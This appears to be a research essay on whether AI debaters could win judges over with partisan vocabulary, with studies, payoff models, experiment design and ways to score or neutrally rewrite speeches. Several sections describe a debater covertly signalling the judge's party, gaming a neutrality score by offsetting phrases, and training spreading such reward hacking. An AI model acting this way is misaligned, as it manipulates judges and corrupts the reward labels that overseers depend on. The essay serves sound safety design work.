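People let a machine stand for a political group, even though it has no party and can't vote, as most judges know. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot that answered as a typical member of the other party. Afterwards, their warmth toward that party had risen by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale.

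A judge may also trust a machine for its apparent politics without thinking of it as a fellow party member, if the judge suspects that its makers or training text lean one way. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party. The strongest version of this message added facts suggesting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with that party.

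Among people who read no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who read the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share who changed their minds completely was 34.4% with no warning and 22.1% with the strongest one. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, which didn't mention a party, had no detectable effect, so the reduction depended on the direction of the bias.

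People who had read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more. A debate judge who suspects one debater is on the other side might likewise question it harder. That could expose real errors, but only in that debater's arguments.

These results concern a penalty for seeming to belong to the out-group. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't tell anyone that ChatGPT leaned toward their own party, so we can't tell from their experiment whether doing so would have made it more persuasive. In human speech, slanted wording seems to lower trust among opponents more than it raises trust among allies. If the same is true of machines, an AI debater may gain more by avoiding the opposing side's phrases than by using those of the judge's side.

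Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, assigned 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to chat with a model that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. Participants' feelings toward the parties changed, but their positions on the issue did not, even when the chatbot that disagreed with them claimed to belong to their party.

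Agreement also affected people's satisfaction more than party did. Compared with people whose chatbot agreed with them and shared their party, satisfaction on a five-point scale was 0.28 points lower when the chatbot agreed but came from the other party, 0.80 points lower when it disagreed but shared their party, and 0.71 points lower when it disagreed and came from the other party. A shared party did not make disagreement more pleasant. This is evidence against a strong effect of party on verdicts, but it is not decisive, because the participants had picked issues they cared about and already had opinions on. A judge who is unsure which debater is right may rely more on cues about who is speaking.

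In all three experiments, participants responded to an announced side and did not have to infer it from vocabulary. Wording alone would be a weaker cue, and some people miss even strong cues. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 527 of the 1,983 participants failed a check of whether they understood the chatbot's stance.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans discuss policy proposals with models for three minutes. Participants weren't told which side a model would take, so they had to work it out themselves. Models instructed to argue for one side shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points more than models without such instructions, which had no detectable effect. People moved about 6 points less toward the model's side when it argued against their party. The researchers had predicted no such difference, and an earlier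 pilot had suggested otherwise, so they want the result replicated. A simpler explanation than identity is that a Democrat, for example, may resist a conservative argument because it is conservative, whoever seems to be making it.

### When the position already reveals a side

A debater that argues for repealing the estate tax sounds Republican whatever it calls the tax. Kim and colleagues note that many issues are so closely tied to the parties that a person's party is easy to guess from their position. On those issues, partisan wording can add little.

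How much an observer can learn from a debater's wording depends on what the debater's position already suggests about its party. In an invented example, a debater uses a phrase that is three times as common in the judge's party as in the other. The table shows how sure an ideal observer would be, before and after the phrase, that the debater belongs to the judge's party.

| What the debater's position suggests | Before the phrase | After the phrase | Increase |
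|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's party | 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| Neither party | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| The other party | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

The judge therefore learns the most from wording when the question has no connection to a party, and the next most when the position goes against the judge's party. The table is based on the assumption that the phrase is equally informative in all three cases, which won't be true if the phrase signals a position more than a party.

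Both of the more promising cases have a drawback for the debater. Questions unrelated to politics offer few natural openings for partisan phrases. A debater arguing about who stole a necklace has little reason to mention taxes, though it could do so in an aside. And when the position goes against the judge's party, in-group wording may seem fake. A Republican judge who hears "death tax" from a debater defending the tax may conclude that the debater is only trying to sound Republican. When Kim and colleagues made chatbots break with their party's expected position, participants thought the chatbots were less typical of that party. Participants who heard disagreement from their own side also came to feel slightly cooler toward their party.

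If a coin toss decides which side each debater argues, a judge who keeps this in mind should infer nothing about a debater from its position. The debater still chooses its words, though, so a careful judge might infer more from the wording than from the position. This would make the signal stronger for the people who understand the procedure best.

### What the opponent can do

The other debater can use the same phrases. If both sound equally Republican, a Republican judge has no reason to favor either for its wording. Competition could cancel the advantage without any intervention, although it would also lead both debaters to use the judge's vocabulary. Suppose a debater gains 5 points if only it uses that vocabulary, loses 5 if only its opponent does, and gains nothing if both or neither do. Each debater then does better by using the vocabulary, whatever the other does.

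Copying the other side's wording can weaken a debater's own case, however. The term "death tax" helps an opponent of the estate tax, but a defender who copies it has to describe its own policy in hostile terms. The side whose position fits the judge's party can often use that party's vocabulary without weakening its argument. Both debaters can easily copy true synonyms such as "kinds" and "types", but hardly any judge would notice them.

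The opponent can also point out the wording, and the experiment by Liu and colleagues offers some evidence that this might work. After the verdict, they asked judges whether either side had seemed biased, and only 30% correctly identified the side that had used a technique such as jargon. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. If noticing the technique caused the difference, and a warning raised the share of judges who noticed from 30% to 60%, the overall share choosing the side that used it would fall from 58.5% to 54%. But the judges who noticed may simply have been more careful, in which case warning the others would have less effect.

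Pointing out partisan wording may also be less effective than pointing out jargon. Jargon fails once the judge sees it as padding, but a warning about Republican language may only tell a Republican judge which debater is an ally. The opponent would have to persuade the judge that the language is insincere, which is harder than pointing it out.

A third response is to return to the evidence, which would avoid an argument about whether a debater's wording sounds Republican. Among judges in the detective-story experiment who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues don't know whether directing other judges to such evidence would help them as much.

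### When a hidden signal beats an open claim

A debater could openly tell a conservative judge, "As a conservative, I oppose this tax," instead of hinting at its side. In the payoff model by van der Does and colleagues, an open signal is always better than a covert one when every listener is in the in-group. But an open claim is riskier in a debate because the opponent can object to it, the designers can write a rule against it, and the judge may find it ridiculous coming from a machine.

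Let p be the expected cost of all these reactions, and let b be what the debater gains if the judge picks up the signal and likes it. With the detection rates that van der Does and colleagues estimated for in-group listeners, 0.8 for an open signal and 0.6 for a covert one, the expected gains over saying nothing political are:

open claim = 0.8b − p

covert wording = 0.6b

Covert wording is better than an open claim when 0.6b > 0.8b − p, or p > 0.2b. If the judge's approval raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, covert wording is better once the expected penalty for an open claim exceeds 1 point. A forfeit in an even contest lowers the chance of winning by 50 points, so any forfeit risk above 2% exceeds that threshold. When p exceeds 0.8b, an open claim is worse than silence, but covert wording still helps the debater. A rule that bans only open identity claims could therefore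 push debaters toward partisan vocabulary instead of neutral language.

This calculation is only illustrative, because the probabilities come from people reading political tweets and nobody has measured b for an AI debater. The formula also assumes no penalty for covert wording. With a penalty q, the condition becomes p − q > 0.2b, so designers could offset the advantage of covert wording by discouraging both kinds of signal.

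The debater also has to guess the judge's side correctly. Suppose it does so with probability g, and loses c if it guesses wrong and the judge notices the wording, which out-group listeners did half the time. Covert wording is then better than not signaling only when 0.6gb > 0.5(1 − g)c. If c is three times b, the debater must be right more than 71% of the time. GPT-4o was less accurate than that when it guessed Reddit users' parties from single texts, though newer models may not be.

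### How training could reward the wording

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to produce reward labels, the scores a model learns from during training. If a debater's wording influences the judge's verdict, it also influences the label, even if the debater didn't intend to flatter anyone.

Even a style with a small advantage can then spread. Suppose a model uses a partisan style in 1% of its debates, and this style beats its neutral style 52% of the time. If each round of training makes a style more common in proportion to how often it wins, the odds of the partisan style rise by about 4% per round. After nearly 120 rounds, the model uses it in half of its debates. Real training is messier, but this process doesn't require the model to plan, or even to represent the judge's party.

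Training rewards partisan wording only if the judges' reactions to it don't cancel out. A phrase that wins over as many Republican judges as it loses Democratic ones earns no reward on average, unless the model can tell which kind of judge it faces. The reactions would no longer cancel out if debaters were given a profile of the judge, or if most of the judges belonged to one party, which can easily happen by accident. In one of the synonym experiments by Sloman, Oppenheimer and DeDeo, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one. A model trained on verdicts from such a group might learn to use Democratic phrases with everyone, and its designers might mistake the result for neutral prose.

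It is unclear whether training would discover this. Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use, so their results show that judges are vulnerable, but not that a model would find the weakness on its own. A critic model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did learn without instruction that its AI judge favored long answers. But unlike length, which helps with any judge who has that bias, partisan wording helps only with judges who share the politics it signals.

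### The missing experiment

To answer this question, researchers would need to run an experiment in which judges read the same arguments in different political vocabularies. They would use debates on factual questions whose answers they know. They would write one debater's speeches in three versions, using neutral terms, phrases typical of Republicans, or phrases typical of Democrats, and keep the opponent's speeches neutral. Each judge would read one debate, and the researchers would know the judge's party from an earlier survey.

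Researchers should replace only the chosen phrases in each speech, because asking a model to rewrite the speech could also change the quality of its arguments. The debaters that Carro and colleagues studied were more persuasive when they defended answers they would have given anyway, so a model might also argue better in one political voice than in another.

Even when the arguments are identical, wording can frame the issue differently. "Death tax" can make the tax itself look worse, and a verdict that changes for this reason isn't evidence that the judge responded to the debater's political identity. One solution is to use the phrase where it has no bearing on the question. In a debate about whether a city finished its road repairs on budget, a debater could mention in passing that some of the money came from the state's "death tax" or "estate tax". If a Republican judge believes the debater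 more after reading "death tax" than after reading "estate tax", the phrase must have affected how the judge saw the debater.

The partisan wording should appear equally often on the correct and the incorrect side, and each side should speak first in half the debates, because speaking order strongly affects judges' decisions. The human judges in the detective-story experiment were right 63% of the time when the correct side went first and 41% when it went second. The model judge used by Carro and colleagues had the opposite bias, favoring whichever debater spoke second.

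Judges would give an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. Researchers could then count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 study. Judges would guess each debater's party, and say how sure they were, only after the final verdict, because asking earlier would draw their attention to the wording.

Average accuracy could hide the effect of in-group wording on judges. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time with neutral wording, and in-group wording makes them 5 percentage points more likely to pick the side that uses it. Accuracy rises to 65% when the correct side uses the wording and falls to 55% when the incorrect side does. If each side uses it equally often, the average is still 60%, even though the wording changes one verdict in twenty. Researchers therefore have to report the two cases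 separately.

Two further variations would test the objection that a machine has no party. In one, researchers would tell judges that both debaters are copies of the same model and that a coin toss decided their positions. In the other, researchers would present the same speeches as the work of people, and would have to tell judges the truth afterwards. If in-group wording helps the supposed human debaters but not the machines, judges don't extend their party loyalty to software.

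The judges have to be real people. When models simulated the participants in the COVID-19 study, their verdicts after a debate matched those of the people they were imitating only 66% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Antelmi and colleagues found that giving a model a partisan role made its endorsements much more polarized, so simulated Republicans and Democrats might exaggerate the effect that the experiment is meant to measure.

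The number of judges depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Take a shift from 50% to 55% in the share who choose a debater, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size if it exists. The number needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely options. Because the formula divides by the square of the shift, small effects require large samples.

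| Shift in verdicts | Judges per condition |
|---|---|
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 8.6 points | about 530 |

An experiment with three wording conditions would need about 4,700 judges to detect a five-point shift. At the $4.50 per person that Liu and colleagues paid before bonuses, the judges would cost about $21,000. Getting separate results for Republicans and Democrats would double the cost.

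Researchers could use fewer judges by giving the judge's own vocabulary to debater A in half the debates and to debater B in the other half. If the wording raises its user's win rate from 50% to 55%, A wins 55% of verdicts in the first half and 45% in the second. About 390 judges in each half are enough to detect that 10-point gap. But this design can't show whether judges are rewarding in-group wording or punishing neutral wording, so it would work best as a first test.

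With 1,570 judges in each condition, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points either way. A result near zero could therefore rule out a five-point effect, but not the two-point advantage that was enough to spread a partisan style in the training example.

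## Scoring and rewriting partisan wording in a debate

Nobody has measured how much partisan wording affects a debate judge's verdict, but the people who run debates can already check transcripts for such wording. They could score each speech by how strongly its wording points to one party. They could also rewrite speeches in more neutral language before the judge reads them.

### From phrases to a score

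The score builds on ρ, the probability that an observer who starts with even odds gives to "Republican" after one phrase. A phrase's log odds, ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)), are positive if it leans Republican and negative if it leans Democratic. Adding up the log odds of all the phrases in a speech gives a total, S, which converts back into a probability:

probability that the speaker is a Republican = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

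In an invented example, a debater's speech contains one famous Republican phrase and two mild ones, and the three occur independently.

| Phrase | ρ | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Famous phrase | 0.94 | 2.8 |
| First mild phrase | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Second mild phrase | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| Whole speech | 0.97 | 3.6 |

If the debater replaces the famous phrase with a term that both parties use equally often, S falls to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69. Banning famous phrases therefore removes only part of the signal.

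That result assumes an observer who knows every frequency. To predict how sure a human reader would be, designers would have to ask people to guess speakers' parties and then estimate how much weight readers give each phrase. Suppose readers give the famous phrase its full weight and the mild ones a fifth of theirs. A reader would then be 95% sure of the debater's party before the famous phrase is replaced and 54% sure afterward. The replacement might therefore remove nearly the whole signal for a human judge, but a model judge with better estimates of the frequencies could still infer the party from the mild phrases.

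Repetition can inflate the score. Based on the 2005 counts from Congress, one use of "death tax" gives a probability of 0.85. Four uses would give 0.999 if each were independent evidence, but someone who has said "death tax" once will probably say it again. Counting each phrase once per speech is crude, but it avoids this false certainty.

A debater could also game the total score. If training penalizes a high total in either direction, a debater can offset one famous Republican phrase (2.8 points) with seven mild Democratic ones (0.4 points each) and score zero. A human judge who recognizes only the famous phrase would still take the debater for a Republican. Designers should therefore check the most partisan single phrase as well as the total.

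### What the score gets wrong

Some phrases look partisan only because of the topic. In the Congress of 2015–16, "gun violence" had a ρ of 0.04, so anyone debating whether gun violence had risen in Chicago would score as a Democrat. Comparing the two debaters' scores helps, because phrases that both need to discuss the question cancel out. But arguing for stricter gun laws will still lead a debater to use more Democratic phrases than the opponent.

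A stricter method scores only the choice between rival names for the same thing. For example, it measures how often each party says "death tax" when it mentions the estate tax, regardless of how often it brings up the tax. However, someone has to compile the rival names by hand, and many partisan phrases have no rival name.

Lists of phrases also go out of date. A list from 2008 would have counted "American people" for the wrong side by 2015. Designers can rebuild the list from recent speech, but a shorter period has less text, so the estimates are noisier.

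Terms coded for a small group are harder to detect. Few members of either party say "wonder-working power", so a list based on party averages would give it a partisan score near zero, although an evangelical judge might recognize it at once. Designers would need word counts from the group's own writing or a language model that can recognize the code. Even the best recent detector missed about a third of coded expressions.

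Finally, a simple count doesn't separate quoting a phrase from using it. In the 2015 House debate, Mike Thompson, a Democrat, said "death tax" four times to attack the phrase. Without those four, the Democrats' share of its occurrences falls from 30.8% to 22.9%, and the probability that someone who says it is a Republican rises from 74% to 80%. An AI debater who warned the judge about the phrase, as Thompson did, would score as a Republican.

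Ignoring everything inside quotation marks would fix this, but then a debater could use any partisan phrase by quoting it. The marks themselves can also signal a political side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 techniques that can slant a model's answer while it appears objective. One is scare quotes, which are quotation marks put around an opponent's term to suggest that it isn't legitimate.

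### Rewriting speeches in neutral language

A neutral rewriter finds and replaces loaded words while trying to keep the meaning. Older systems learned this from examples, such as the Wikipedia sentences that Pryzant and colleagues published in 2019, each paired with an editor's more neutral version. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for news written by language models, still uses a rewriter trained on those pairs, with a language model as a backup for sentences that the rewriter changes too little. Together they reduced a separate detection program's estimate of the probability of bias by 91.5%.

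*AutoJourn* checked whether rewriting preserved the content by measuring how many words the original and the rewrite shared, and the overlap fell only slightly. This is a weak test of meaning, because a rewrite that changed "rose" to "fell" would reverse the claim while keeping almost every word.

In *UnBias-Plus*, Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) measured meaning more directly. They trained two small language models to find biased phrases, explain the problem and suggest replacements. They tested the models on 350 samples of news text, half of them biased, and used GPT-4o-mini to grade much of the output.

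| Measure | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 57.5% | 60.6% |
| Biased words found | 85% | 71% |
| Meaning kept, out of 5 | 4.09 | 4.18 |
| Needless edits avoided, out of 5 | 3.97 | 4.44 |
| Fabricated content | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The larger model was better at leaving unbiased text alone but found fewer of the biased words. Neither model is safe to use unchecked in a debate. If the fabrication rates apply to each edited phrase, a speech with twenty edits would have a 52% chance of containing at least one invented detail with the larger model and a 66% chance with the smaller one. The judge might then blame the debater for the model's error.

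Removing 60% of the bias can also still leave a debater's party fairly easy to guess. If a rewriter removed 60% of the log odds in the invented speech, S would fall from 3.6 to about 1.4, and an ideal observer would still be 80% sure of the debater's party. This is only an illustration, because these bias scores aren't log odds.

Both systems relied on automated graders, which may be too generous. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that language models' rewrites made readers more receptive to news from across the party divide, but that the models overestimated how well the rewrites worked. According to the paper, a reader may accept that an article uses neutral language and still distrust it. In a debate, the most useful test would be to ask people to guess each debater's party from the original speech and from the rewrite.

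Graders should score neutrality and accuracy separately, so that a better tone can't offset a lost fact. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) does this for Wikipedia sentences. A rewrite fails on neutrality if it replaces the original problem with a new one that is about as bad, and it gets the lowest mark for preservation if it removes, contradicts or invents a key fact.

The same rewriter could edit both debaters' speeches, and each debater could reject edits that changed its meaning. If the judge never sees the original wording, that wording can't affect the verdict, so training wouldn't reward partisan phrases. But any slant in the rewriter would affect every debate. This is a real risk, since every chatbot in Rozado's study sounded more like the Democrats than the Republicans.

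### Do neutral words exist?

A rewriter that removes "death tax" has to replace it, and the obvious choice is "estate tax", the legal name. But by the 2005 counts, "estate tax" has a ρ of 0.12 and log odds of −2.0, so using it in the invented speech lowers S to −1.2. An ideal observer who was 97% sure that the debater was a Republican is now 77% sure that the debater is a Democrat.

"Estate tax" is neutral in that it expresses little praise or blame, but it is still evidence about the speaker's politics, because Democrats say it much more often. In their list of techniques, Phan and colleagues pair "death tax" with "inheritance tax", which is the wrong name for the federal tax. An inheritance tax falls on the people who receive property, while the federal tax falls on the estate before anyone receives it.

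A plain description, such as "the federal tax on the property of people who have died", is accurate and is neither party's usual term. But if listeners expect one party's members to use their own term, they may guess that a speaker who doesn't use it belongs to the other party. Suppose Republicans use the plain description 2% of the time when they mention the tax, and Democrats use it 6% of the time. A listener who began by thinking the speaker equally likely to belong to either party should be 75% sure, after hearing the description, that the speaker is a Democrat.

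In some disputes, every term seems to take a side. An opponent of abortion may say "unborn child", and a supporter of abortion rights may say "fetus". "Fetus" is the medical word, but opponents of abortion may hear it as a refusal to admit that there is a child, which is the point in dispute. "The pregnancy" avoids both words, but they can object to it for the same reason.

General definitions of neutrality don't settle such cases. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which had language models rate encyclopedia articles for political bias, based its definition on Wikipedia's policy. Under that definition, a neutral article should, among other things, use fact-focused language, avoid judgmental language and represent all significant views fairly. That rules out "the horrible death tax", but it doesn't help when the two sides disagree about which noun is judgmental. The models' ratings changed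 little when the researchers varied the definition and the instructions, and 86% stayed the same. This consistency doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats would accept the ratings.

Radwan and colleagues recommend treating their tool as an assistant, not the final authority on neutrality, because communities can interpret the same phrase differently. In a debate, reviewers from both parties could check the replacement wording.

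### Plain description or each side's own terms

The case for plain description is stronger when the question is factual. Whether the tax raised more money this year than last doesn't depend on its name, so both debaters can use a description without weakening their arguments. In the experiments by Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler, Democrats and Republicans both accepted neutral statements as accurate. But a description can leave out relevant information. When the Associated Press stopped using "illegal immigrant", it often stopped mentioning legal status too.

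In a debate about whether the estate tax is fair, the name used for the tax can be part of the argument. A debater who says "death tax" is suggesting that a death is a bad time to impose a tax. If the rules ban that phrase but allow "estate tax", only one debater has to give up its usual language. A judge who learns about the ban may also think the organizers favor one side.

The alternative is to let both debaters use their own terms and tell the judge in advance which party prefers which. This makes the covert signal open, so the opponent doesn't have to use part of a turn exposing it. But a Republican judge may still trust the debater who says "death tax", and the explanation may even help the judge work out which debater to trust. That risk seems too great to accept for a little more freedom of expression on questions of fact, but it may be acceptable on questions of value, where removing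 the terms can remove part of the argument.

Debaters could also agree on terms before they start. If they can't, both could use an arbitrary label that neither party uses, such as "Tax A". The judge would probably translate the label into a familiar name, but neither debater would have chosen that name.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies that build language models have written rules on loaded wording, mainly for assistants that answer users' questions. Some of the rules conflict when a model has to argue for one side.

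Anthropic asks Claude to prefer neutral terms and also wants it to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means presenting each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. These aims may conflict, because a supporter of repeal might not recognize a case against the "estate tax" as their own. Sounding neither conservative nor liberal is a better goal for an explainer than for a debater, whose position may already sound partisan.

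Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, the assistant was supposed to avoid "subjective terms" on controversial topics unless it was quoting someone or citing a source (OpenAI, 2025). Developers and users could override this default, and the assistant was generally supposed to help when someone asked for an argument from one side. A model assigned to argue against the "death tax" would therefore have had considerable freedom to use that term.

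OpenAI published an updated Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its guidance follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update also retires much of the detailed style guidance. The October 2025 wording on subjective terms may no longer apply, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

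The new Spec adds guidance on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adjust to this information without overgeneralizing and, when possible, work it in silently or naturally. That makes sense when an assistant's user dislikes long answers. But a debater that treated its judge the same way might silently adopt the judge's political vocabulary, so debate designers would need a separate rule against that.

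### What their tests measure

OpenAI's evaluation of political bias penalizes answers that mirror and amplify a user's slant. It also penalizes "user invalidation", which includes putting the user's phrasing in scare quotes. A model that receives an angry question about the "death tax" can therefore lose marks for joining the user's attack or for putting the term in scare quotes. The evaluation doesn't test whether a reader could guess a political party from the model's own wording.

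Anthropic's evaluation compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, but it doesn't count partisan phrases. Anthropic acknowledges that testing only the length of answers would miss "subtle bias in word choice", and that fewer models could pass a test with more criteria.

Neutral-sounding language can mislead a grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when GPT-5 graded some of the same answers, it sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response seemed helpful and neutral but had not engaged with the request.

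Phan and colleagues compare rhetoric more closely. They ask a model to argue that each topic in 50 pairs, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, is good, bad, right or wrong. A judge model then looks for differences between the two answers, using the list of 38 techniques, which includes issue labels such as "death tax". This produces a score for "sentiment consistency", which the table compares with scores on Anthropic's public set of paired requests.

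| Model | Even-handedness | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that a model can help both sides about equally and still describe them differently. Some of the difference may be justified, because the paired topics aren't always equivalent. For example, drag shows and beauty pageants are open to different criticisms. The score also combines all the techniques, so it doesn't measure how much of the inconsistency comes from partisan names.

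Instructions alone improved Claude Opus 4.7's wording but made the model less helpful. With Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The model became more balanced partly by helping less, which would be a serious fault in a debater.

Training worked better. For each topic, Phan and colleagues generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, then rewarded a small model, Qwen3-14B, for answers midway between the two. They multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so a balanced but evasive answer received little reward. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The method depends on the two generated answers being equally partisan. If one is milder, the midpoint will lean toward the other, and the model will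 learn to lean the same way.

Debate designers could similarly multiply the reward for winning by a score for neutral wording. In the earlier example of a partisan style that beats a neutral one 52% of the time, cutting the reward for partisan wins by 8% would remove the advantage, since 0.52 × 0.92 is just under 0.48. But the score would detect only the phrases on its list, so training could still favor other partisan phrases.
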